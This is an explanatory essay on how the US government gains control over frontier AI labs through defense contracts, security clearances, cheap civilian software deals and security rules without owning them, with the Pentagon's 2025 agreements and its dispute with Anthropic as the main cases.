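# Soft nationalization of AI labs through defense contracts and government integration

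## State control without ownership: what soft nationalization means

Soft nationalization is a gradual increase in state control over a private company through contracts, rules, access and personnel, without a transfer of ownership. In ordinary nationalization, a government buys or seizes a company's assets and then runs them. In American debate, "soft nationalization" has come to describe the federal government's dealings with the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Shareholders own these companies and executives run them, but since 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has brought their models onto military networks, and other agencies have sought to examine new models before release. Counting these ties is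 easier than determining how far they let the government change a lab's decisions.

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), a paper for the research organization Convergence Analysis, gave the idea its usual form. Cheng and Katzke predicted that government control would grow gradually, as officials responded to mounting security worries by adding one policy lever after another, with outright nationalization as a last resort. They doubted a forecast that Washington would merge the labs into a single state-run project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Officials would fear that a takeover would slow the labs down and lose the country its technological lead. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out, since Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had integrated their AI work deeply into the rest of their businesses. And the government could probably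 get what it wanted by less drastic means.

The list has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. The management group covers monitoring, permanent government liaisons inside a lab, seats on its board, joint research and contracts. The operations group limits what a lab may train, whom it may sell to, how customers may use its models and how much computing power it may have. The security group includes staff clearances, classification of research, cybersecurity rules and a switch an agency could use to shut down a model. The financial group ranges from special taxes and minority shareholdings to full acquisition. The options within each set range from mild to severe. Limits on development, for example, range from requiring labs to report large training runs to banning such runs.

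Three hypothetical scenarios in the paper show how the government could combine these levers. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers, and Washington responds with travel limits on key staff, liaisons in the labs and research funding. In 2029, it responds to intelligence about Chinese drone swarms with security clearances, board seats and export controls on research. The government buys a company outright only in the third scenario, set in 2035, after a biotech startup's model has made bioweapons easy to design.

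The list relies on a distinction between owning a lab and controlling it. In discussion of the paper, Cheng and Katzke suggested that Washington cares about a few kinds of control, such as control over cyber operations, weapons work and China's access to the technology. It could have those and leave a lab's commercial products mostly alone. Owning the lab might add little, and would bring legal and political trouble. The distinction is sound, but the list blurs it by including a majority shareholding, which is ownership. The framework is also hard to prove wrong as a forecast, because a spectrum that runs from a one-off contract to a buyout will fit almost anything a government does.

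### Four channels of influence

Sorting the levers by how they act on a company, rather than by topic, leaves four channels: money, access, people and legal compulsion.

Contracts give the government financial influence over a lab because it can attach terms to its payments and stop paying. The strength of that influence depends on how large the payments are relative to the lab's other income. A sum that would keep a small contractor in business may matter little to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

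Access means entry to the state's networks and secrets. A company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that it may handle classified information up to a given level. It needs further approvals before its model can run on a classified network. No private customer can provide a substitute for the clearance or the approvals.

Government and AI labs also influence each other through personnel, outside the terms of any contract. Technology executives take commissions as reserve officers or sit on defense advisory boards, and former officials join labs. Each side learns how the other thinks and whom to call. The effect on any particular decision is hard to trace and may well favor the company.

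Legal compulsion does not require the company's agreement. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Export controls and the supply chain risk designation are also forms of legal compulsion. The designation is a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the company from certain contracts. Sometimes a threat may be enough. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s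 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

A dispute in one channel can spread to another. When Anthropic refused a contract term in early 2026, the Pentagon responded with the designation, moving the dispute from contract negotiation to compulsion.

### Leverage as the other side's dependence

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by threatening harm or withholding a benefit that the party cannot easily replace. The condition about replacement comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) criticized scholars for treating power as a trait of a person or group, and wrote that saying X has power is empty unless one specifies over whom. He expressed the relation as Pab = Dba, meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or block, and falls with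 how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternative.

A lab that earns little from defense work, and could earn that money elsewhere, barely depends on the government for revenue. A lab with foreign customers depends on the government much more for permission to export, because it badly wants that permission and no other government can issue it.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. This power is a potential, so it becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to do. If a lab signs a contract that it sought, on terms it likes, the signing is not evidence of how much leverage the government has, however large the contract is.

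Dependence can run both ways, so the relation has a second equation, Pba = Dab. Each party may hold a great deal of power over the other, and the difference between the two is the advantage. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a military that mostly rents its AI and has limited capacity to oversee the models it relies on. Its main example is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces. Citing press reports, Toh and Mullins also say it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's Claude models. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) likewise described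 military users as slow to give Claude up, although Michael had said he was "pretty confident" of a quick phase-out.

Emerson listed four changes that restore balance. The weaker party can want the thing less, find it elsewhere, become more valuable to the stronger party, or deprive that party of alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. Labs could turn down defense work, build up commercial sales, make themselves indispensable to military users, or refuse the same terms together. The Pentagon has the same options wherever it is the dependent side. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a 2026 release, announced deals with eight companies and promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", which in Emerson's terms meant cultivating alternatives.

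He distinguished these moves from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance is less painful. A lab does this when it rewrites its usage policy, the contractual list of things customers may not do with its model, to match what the Pentagon wants. This ends the dispute, but leaves the lab as dependent as before and just as exposed to the next demand.

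### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard terms and conditions. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI labs were instead other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the parties as starting from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiating whatever terms suit the project. Congress first allowed this in 1989, for research, and later extended it to prototypes and production. The agreements appeal partly to companies that dislike government accounting systems and worry about their intellectual property. The Pentagon's commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programs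 on the Pentagon's software acquisition track.

The law still limits these agreements to research, prototypes and the production that follows. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) suggests Congress could loosen that limit. A commercial chatbot can already qualify, because the statute counts a new application of commercial technology to defense as a prototype. If the prototype succeeds, and the company won the original award in a competition, the Pentagon may give it the production work without another competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), rivals have more limited routes for protesting such awards than in ordinary procurement, and those routes are spread across more courts. A small first agreement can therefore be worth much more to a lab than its price, which gives the lab some reason to stay in the Pentagon's favor.

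Negotiating from a blank sheet also affects control, because the two sides have to bargain over what the military may do with a model. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the model for every legal purpose, including those the developer's usage policy prohibits. Whether an agreement contains this clause depends on what each side wants and which one gives way.

The announced value of a contract can be its ceiling, the most the government may spend, and the amount committed can be far lower. GAO cites an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for the Army. The ten-year agreement was worth up to $21.9 billion, but the Army later cut the program back and by April 2025 had committed about $1.4 billion, some 6 percent of the original figure. A lab deciding whether to risk a contract would be mistaken to count the full ceiling as money it stands to lose.

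The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from DISA, the Pentagon's information systems agency, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm a breach would do. The cloud provider AWS has regions approved at every level.

| Impact Level | Information | AWS regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Ordinary US regions |
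| 4 | Controlled unclassified: sensitive, but not secret | GovCloud |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Secret Region |

The guide does not cover missions above Secret. Pentagon officials also refer to an Impact Level 7, which Federal News Network describes as supporting highly restricted data. GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, began at Level 5, and the 2026 agreements with eight companies cover Levels 6 and 7.

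Under the DISA guide, a cloud provider needs a provisional authorization for the relevant level, and the military office that wants the service then needs an authority to operate. From Level 4 upward, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other US persons, and the data must stay under US jurisdiction. Level 6 is limited to government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks. At all levels, the Pentagon must be able to keep exclusive control of the encryption keys to its stored data. Each higher level lets a lab do more sensitive work and probably lets it see less of what users do with the model, which would make a usage policy harder to enforce.

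### The dispute over the term

The plainest objection is that buying things is not nationalization. Governments attach conditions when they buy trucks and software, and no one supposes that they control the makers. Readers made a similar objection to Cheng and Katzke when the paper appeared, arguing that most industries are heavily regulated and that a contract or an oversight rule is far from a takeover. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label did not suit many of the individual levers, but defended it as a name for the whole spectrum. That conceded much of the objection. A purchase begins to look like control, rather than an ordinary sale, when the seller has no practical way to refuse or when the buyer punishes a refusal with public powers that no ordinary customer has.

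The history that Toh and Mullins tell also suggests that "nationalization" gets the direction of change wrong. During the Second World War, government planners set prices and wages and allocated scarce materials. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced technology development and shed its own capacity to produce weapons and manage purchasing. On this view, the AI contracts are a late stage of privatization. Nationalization and privatization could each describe different decisions. The state might gain a say over when a lab releases a model in the same years that it loses the ability to run its own targeting software.

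An article in the Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may release it, who controls access, and who has the final say over its use. A government can acquire one of these powers without the rest. The article nonetheless concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway", and it expects three stages: visibility through reporting and testing, then conditional permission to train and deploy, then integration into defense and intelligence work. That order looks doubtful, because labs were already working on classified networks while government testing before release was still voluntary.

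An umbrella term still has some merit. The Council on Foreign Relations, which prefers the label "state capitalism", argues that examining interventions one at a time has obscured a single evolving pattern in how the Trump administration treats companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts the term "nationalization" and thinks the soft forms share the faults of the hard ones. He argued in June 2026 that all of them rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his account, officials choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and firms learn to court officials. Because AI models produce speech, government pressure on a company can also affect what the public reads. He cites U.S. Steel, where the administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

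By "soft", though, Thierer means equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts federal stakes in 40 companies. But the government's control in the steel case depended on rights that came with a shareholding, and a government that is only a customer cannot veto a plant closure. Thierer also accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so he seems to object mainly to official discretion over particular firms. A reporting rule that binds every large developer avoids that objection. An agreement that officials negotiate from scratch, and that rivals can hardly challenge, is more open to it, and a penalty aimed at a single company is more open still.

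## The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI labs

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four were other transaction agreements for prototypes. The office had already awarded OpenAI's in June, when an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks.

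The CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gave the example of a vacation, for which a chatbot can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can also book the hotels with the traveler's credit card. The office named broad areas of use (warfighting, intelligence, business systems) but no particular tasks. It expected the military to gain experience with frontier models and the labs to understand national security needs better.

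Sources differ on how long the agreements were to last. Anthropic said its agreement was for two years, and procurement records list its end date as July 2027. The official award notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026. A one-year agreement with an option for a second year would explain the difference.

### Two million dollars each

The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of new awards, values each of the three July agreements at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or about 1 percent, committed at signing. The Pentagon had committed the same amount to OpenAI in June. The July list does not name xAI, whose award appears to be the one to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company.

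HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement in a commercial database of federal contracts, showed that the commitment to OpenAI had since risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, as of March 31, 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic, showed no increase, but it was last updated in August 2025. The recorded commitments to the four labs total just under $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million.

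The true total could be higher. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that agreements of this type do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The Trump administration has also been phasing out anonymous access to the database that did list them. Money for later classified work might not appear in public records. The existing records show what the government has committed, but not how much the labs have received. Poulson found that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payout came from elsewhere in the military, through a little-noticed $3.5 million contract for AI training at US Cyber Command.

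Companies and reporters mostly used the larger number. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) refers to a "$200 million-ceiling contract" in the text but omits "ceiling" from the title. Breaking Defense, however, noted that the Pentagon would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option on all four agreements.

A lab that left in the first months would therefore have given up mainly the prospect of future money. HigherGov lists the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as competed, which left open the possibility of production work without a new competition.

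### What the labs agreed to do

The official announcements contained few details about the work. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. It had obtained them by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that went well beyond a sale of software.

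The release may also include drafts, although The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts. One document, a 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement, called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version and then retracted that, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected that language. The dispute does not concern the agreement's original terms, but it is a reason to treat all the released documents with some caution.

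All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The Pentagon could give the labs test datasets built around military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how people use them or soon might, and where the technology is heading, and would comment on its adoption strategy. Under its agreement, Google will "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI" and brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

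Under the contracts, the military would brief the labs on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". Of the published terms, this one bears most directly on a lab's decisions about its own products. A company that learned in a classified briefing that a foreign military was exploiting some capability might delay a release or add a safeguard. But none of the passages quoted by The Intercept requires a lab to act on a briefing or lets the Pentagon hold back a model, so any influence would work by persuasion. Outsiders would struggle to detect that influence, because the briefing would be secret and the lab might have made the same decision anyway.

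Under other terms, the labs' staff would teach and advise the Pentagon. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated scenario. The labs would give presentations at technical meetings, and Google would lead seminars on "responsible AI".

The contracts also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs would predict what dangers their next models might bring. According to the contracts, the labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", and the aim is to help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. Officials would learn something about future models before the public did, although a forecast is much less useful to them than a copy of the model to test.

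Another aim was the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Later amendments added more deliverables, which the government redacted, and a February 2026 amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. These are descriptions of planned work, and The Intercept's account does not establish how many briefings and exercises took place or whether they changed any decisions.

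### Rights in the software, and ways out

Neither of The Intercept's articles quotes a clause on who owns what the labs build. The contract form does not determine ownership either, because the parties negotiate such terms case by case. Pentagon policy and the economics of the deal suggest a likely division of rights, but only the clause itself could confirm it.

The labs almost certainly kept ownership of their models. The CDAO presented the awards as a way of using "commercially available solutions", and a company that sells the same model to millions of other customers would have no reason to sign it over for $2 million.

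The military usually seeks a license, because it needs a developer's permission to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope examines the Pentagon's guide to negotiating rights in AI systems, published in August 2025, a month after the awards. Trope explains that with most equipment, the Pentagon gets the rights to operate and maintain it but not to upgrade it. The original manufacturer then controls all later improvements, a problem known as vendor lock. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report in which the Army and the Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for aircraft such as the C-17 and the F-22 because they lacked rights to the technical data.

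The problem may well be worse with a frontier model than with an aircraft, which a mechanic can repair with the right drawings. Retraining a model requires its weights, the numerical values that training produces, and labs guard these closely. The Pentagon could own every instruction, test and software connection that a lab built around its model and still need the lab for each improvement to the model itself.

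The government has tried to claim more in civilian purchasing. In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that would give the government ownership of its data and any "Custom Developments". The law firm Jenner & Block reads this term to include a fine-tuned model, meaning one that a developer has trained further for a particular customer. The contractor would receive only a limited license, revocable by the government, to use the data and the custom work while carrying out the contract. The draft came after the Pentagon agreements and concerned civilian purchases, so it isn't evidence of what the four labs agreed to, but it does show how far the government might push if it wrote the terms itself.

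The parties can also negotiate the rules for ending an agreement. In ordinary federal contracts, the government can usually end the work for its own convenience. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause also requires the contractor to keep working while it pursues a claim against the government, a requirement seldom found in commercial contracts. The labs were free to bargain for better terms, but The Intercept quotes no termination clause that would show whether they did.

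The Pentagon had committed so little money that it could effectively end an agreement by adding no more. It acted more directly with Anthropic, whose contract was cancelled at the end of February 2026 after talks over classified networks broke down, according to Fortune (2026).

Labs can also leave quietly by finishing the work and not seeking more. Google did this with Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon program in which its software identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel the project. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and refusing to do the work would have gone into the record that officials consult when awarding new contracts. Google completed its work, passed up the follow-on contracts, and won other defense and intelligence business over the next three years.

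### Who influences whom

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. In her view, engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thinks this closeness casts doubt on the limits OpenAI and Anthropic say they have placed on such uses.

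The published terms support what Goodfriend says about closeness more than what she says about the limits. She points out that the labs had signed contracts mentioning "autonomous systems" long before their public stand on autonomous weapons. But that phrase covers self-flying cargo drones and programs that look for intruders on a network, as well as weapons that pick their own targets. A lab could help with the first two and refuse the third without contradicting itself.

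Heidy Khlaaf worries about the labs' influence on government. She is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products, and fears that they will end up deciding life-and-death questions that belong to democratic government.

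Khlaaf had raised a related concern in 2025, soon after the awards. xAI's model Grok had just praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. She told DefenseScoop that companies can always nudge a model toward a particular view, which gives them "far too much control over our military systems". She wanted independent assessment of the companies' claims, and in remarks carried by the AI Now Institute she called it a "core requirement" for military and safety-critical systems.

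Labs know things about their unreleased models that nobody else knows, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them. Talk of catastrophe also may not serve a company, since it can invite regulation as well as sales. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where officials cannot check what they hear. Forecasts from four rivals are easier to check than a forecast from one, but all four labs have an interest in the Pentagon buying more AI, and comparing their forecasts will not correct for that. Her concern fits a wider pattern described in the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*, which finds industry leaders taking a larger part in policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake.

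The Pentagon's CDAO described its method in more mundane terms, as a "commercial-first approach" in which the military buys what the market already makes. Breaking Defense also read the awards as money for widely available products rather than custom research by defense contractors, and noted that reformers in Congress had long pushed for such buying. On this reading, some of the closeness between the labs and the Pentagon is routine, since large software companies often brief important customers on future products and send engineers to help install them.

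This explains most of what the labs agreed to provide, but less of what the Pentagon offered in return. Few customers give a supplier secret briefings in the hope of influencing what it develops and releases, or ask four competing suppliers to help write their purchasing strategy. The agreements gave each side a way to shape the other's thinking, but none of the publicly disclosed terms let either side overrule the other.

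### One-dollar deals for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies could soon buy from two of the same labs for almost nothing. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year. Under the new deal, an agency paid $1 for the year, however many people used the product.

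Deals like these give the government almost no financial leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold money that it is not paying. They matter more for how much the government relies on the labs, which depends on how expensive and difficult it is to switch suppliers. At first the $1 price made it easier to try a rival. An agency could compare ChatGPT and Claude side by side for $2.

The longer an agency uses a product, the harder it is to leave. Employees get used to the product, and offices write procedures around it and connect it to their records. OpenAI's offer included training for federal workers, which is useful to them and also makes them more proficient with OpenAI's tools in particular. The company stood to gain a very large number of users accustomed to its products. It does not seem to have been after the government's data, since it said it would not train its models on what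 agencies typed in or received back.

In 2026 GSA announced the terms that would replace OpenAI's introductory price. From October 1, 2026, agencies would get a 50 percent discount for 27 months and pay by use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said the agency had arranged the first deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. She called paying for use "the next logical step" now that agencies were building AI into regular operations.

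A seller counting on switching costs would choose this sequence of a nominal trial price followed by metered billing once the product had become routine. Still, the terms are mild, with no minimum order or access fee, so an agency can stop buying whenever it likes. The price after the discount expires at the end of 2028 will be a better test of how dependent agencies have become.

GSA says its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. It presumably calculated the savings by comparing the deals with earlier prices. At $191 each, ChatGPT for 3.5 million people would have cost about $670 million a year, which agencies might never have spent.

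GSA's draft contract clause would make switching suppliers somewhat easier. It would give the government ownership of custom work. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that it also includes data portability terms, which would let an agency take its data to another supplier. But portable data does not help with retraining staff, and a version of ChatGPT adapted for one agency would be of little use without OpenAI's underlying model.

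Agencies had to confront the difficulty of replacing an AI supplier sooner than they expected. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using Anthropic's products but allowed six months for the change to prevent disruption, Fortune reported. Officials evidently expected replacement to take real work, even though many agencies could get Claude and its main rival for $1 each.

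## Security clearances and security requirements for AI labs

A lab needs security clearances as well as a contract to see classified information. The July 2025 agreements provided for classified briefings, but a lab's staff can attend only if the company has a facility clearance and they have personal clearances. For Pentagon work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets contractors and their employees and grants both types of clearance. The lab's model also needs approval, through a separate process that covers the computer system it runs on.

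### From sponsor to clearance

A lab cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government contracting office or an already cleared company must sponsor it, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net. The lab must then meet eleven conditions listed by DCSA (2025). Some are matters of fact, such as having a legitimate need for classified information, being organized and located in the United States, and not being banned from federal contracts. Others depend heavily on officials' judgment, such as having a record of integrity and not posing an "unacceptable risk to national security interests".

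The lab signs a security agreement with the Pentagon and names its key managers. Essential managers need clearances at least as high as the facility's, according to *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a primer from the law firm Cooley's site Cooley GO. DCSA processes the company and its managers separately, and *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* notes that nobody gets access until both processes are complete. The managers' applications and fingerprints are due by day 45. DCSA publishes no estimate of how long its decision will take.

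The lab must also disclose its foreign investors, directors and other foreign ties. Under the test in DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if there is a reasonable basis to conclude that foreign dominance over its management may harm its classified work. Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company, because DCSA can accept safeguards, such as a board resolution that excludes a minority investor from classified matters. But cleared companies must report changes in ownership, so a new investor can lead DCSA to review a company's eligibility again.

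The lab's security officer requests clearances for other employees whose jobs require them. Each employee fills in a long questionnaire, and the government investigates them and decides whether to grant the clearance. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. Even cleared employees may see only the classified information their jobs require.

Several offices control these approvals, and each can take back what it gave.

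| Approval | Who grants it | Who can suspend or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A government contracting office or a cleared contractor | The sponsor |
| Facility clearance, including the foreign ownership review | DCSA | DCSA |
| Personnel clearance | DCSA | DCSA, or the president by order |
| Cloud service for federal agencies generally | FedRAMP, a program run by GSA | FedRAMP |
| Cloud service for the Pentagon | DISA | DISA |
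| Use on a particular military system | The office responsible for the system | The same office |

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's progress through this system is on record because the company later sued the Pentagon. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), DCSA vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for work at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5.

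FedRAMP High is the strictest of the program's standard tiers, meant for unclassified systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. Impact Levels 4 and 5 are the Pentagon's two tiers for sensitive unclassified work. The court described the three as the highest cloud certifications for unclassified work, and none of them allows a model to handle classified information.

A lab's clearance is independent of the cloud levels at which its models run. A cleared lab may have a model that runs only on unclassified systems, and a cleared partner can host a lab's model on a secret network. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

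Anthropic gave up much of its ability to see what users did. A monitor in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically.

That policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout the period. DCSA cleared Anthropic anyway, and the court found that the Pentagon did not consider the restrictions a security risk at the time. At least in this case, officials did not use the vetting to make Anthropic change the policy.

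### Duties that already bind suppliers

A cleared lab must follow the government's manual for protecting classified information, run a program to detect insider threats, and report security incidents. These duties apply to the lab's classified work. The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so the manual does little to protect them.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) says companies must reach a set CMMC level to win contracts that involve such information. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, which was to begin in November, and started a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

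The suspension did not repeal the rules. The law firm McDermott notes that contractors must still assess their own security, report the results and affirm that they comply. Careless answers can be expensive, and throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without properly meeting them, according to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*.

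The administration has so far preferred to work through contracts. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, promotes AI for cyber defense but rejects the idea that security requires licenses for AI development. On the civilian side, GSA issued AI purchasing terms in October that agencies could use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A lab can avoid such contract duties by not selling to the government.

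### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab should be able to stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report concluded that labs would need help from national security agencies to reach Level 5.

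The levels became a voluntary standard. Google DeepMind, for example, used them in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how well to protect models with dangerous capabilities.

Congress took a similar approach in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, but did not adopt RAND's scale. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defense secretary to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The strictest requirements apply to the systems the most capable attackers would want, and should give them protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

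The section covers weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a model. If a lab sells the Pentagon a version of its commercial model, the standards could therefore apply to how the lab protects its main product and which research staff can access it. That would give the Pentagon a degree of say over the lab's internal affairs that few customers have with a supplier.

Labs will have no duties under section 1513, though, until the Pentagon writes the standards into their agreements. The law sets no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC, which also began with a provision in a defense act (fiscal 2020), took years to come into effect. The secretary must tailor the requirements narrowly and weigh their benefits against how much they could slow AI development, which gives labs grounds to argue for lighter requirements.

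The form of the labs' agreements also makes the standards harder to apply. Section 1513 applies to any company with "a contract or other agreement" for AI, which seems to include other transaction agreements. But it relies mainly on an amendment to the Pentagon's procurement rules, and those agreements are exempt from most of the rules. The secretary can take "other similar action" instead, and would probably have to for the standards to reach the frontier labs.

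Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI systems and required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes another provision, which calls for a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on preventing the theft of advanced AI, according to Lawfare.

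### Bills for fiscal 2027

The proposals for the following year's act would require more of the labs themselves, but they were still proposals in the fall of 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill that month to protest the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with a Senate committee's.

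The most demanding proposal is a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours, report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. Banks presents the bill as a defense against insider threats.

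The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals "worth $100 million or more". The July 2025 agreements would qualify if officials counted their ceilings, but not if they counted only the sums on record as committed. If ceilings count, a lab could have to keep reporting to the government on its internal security in return for very little money.

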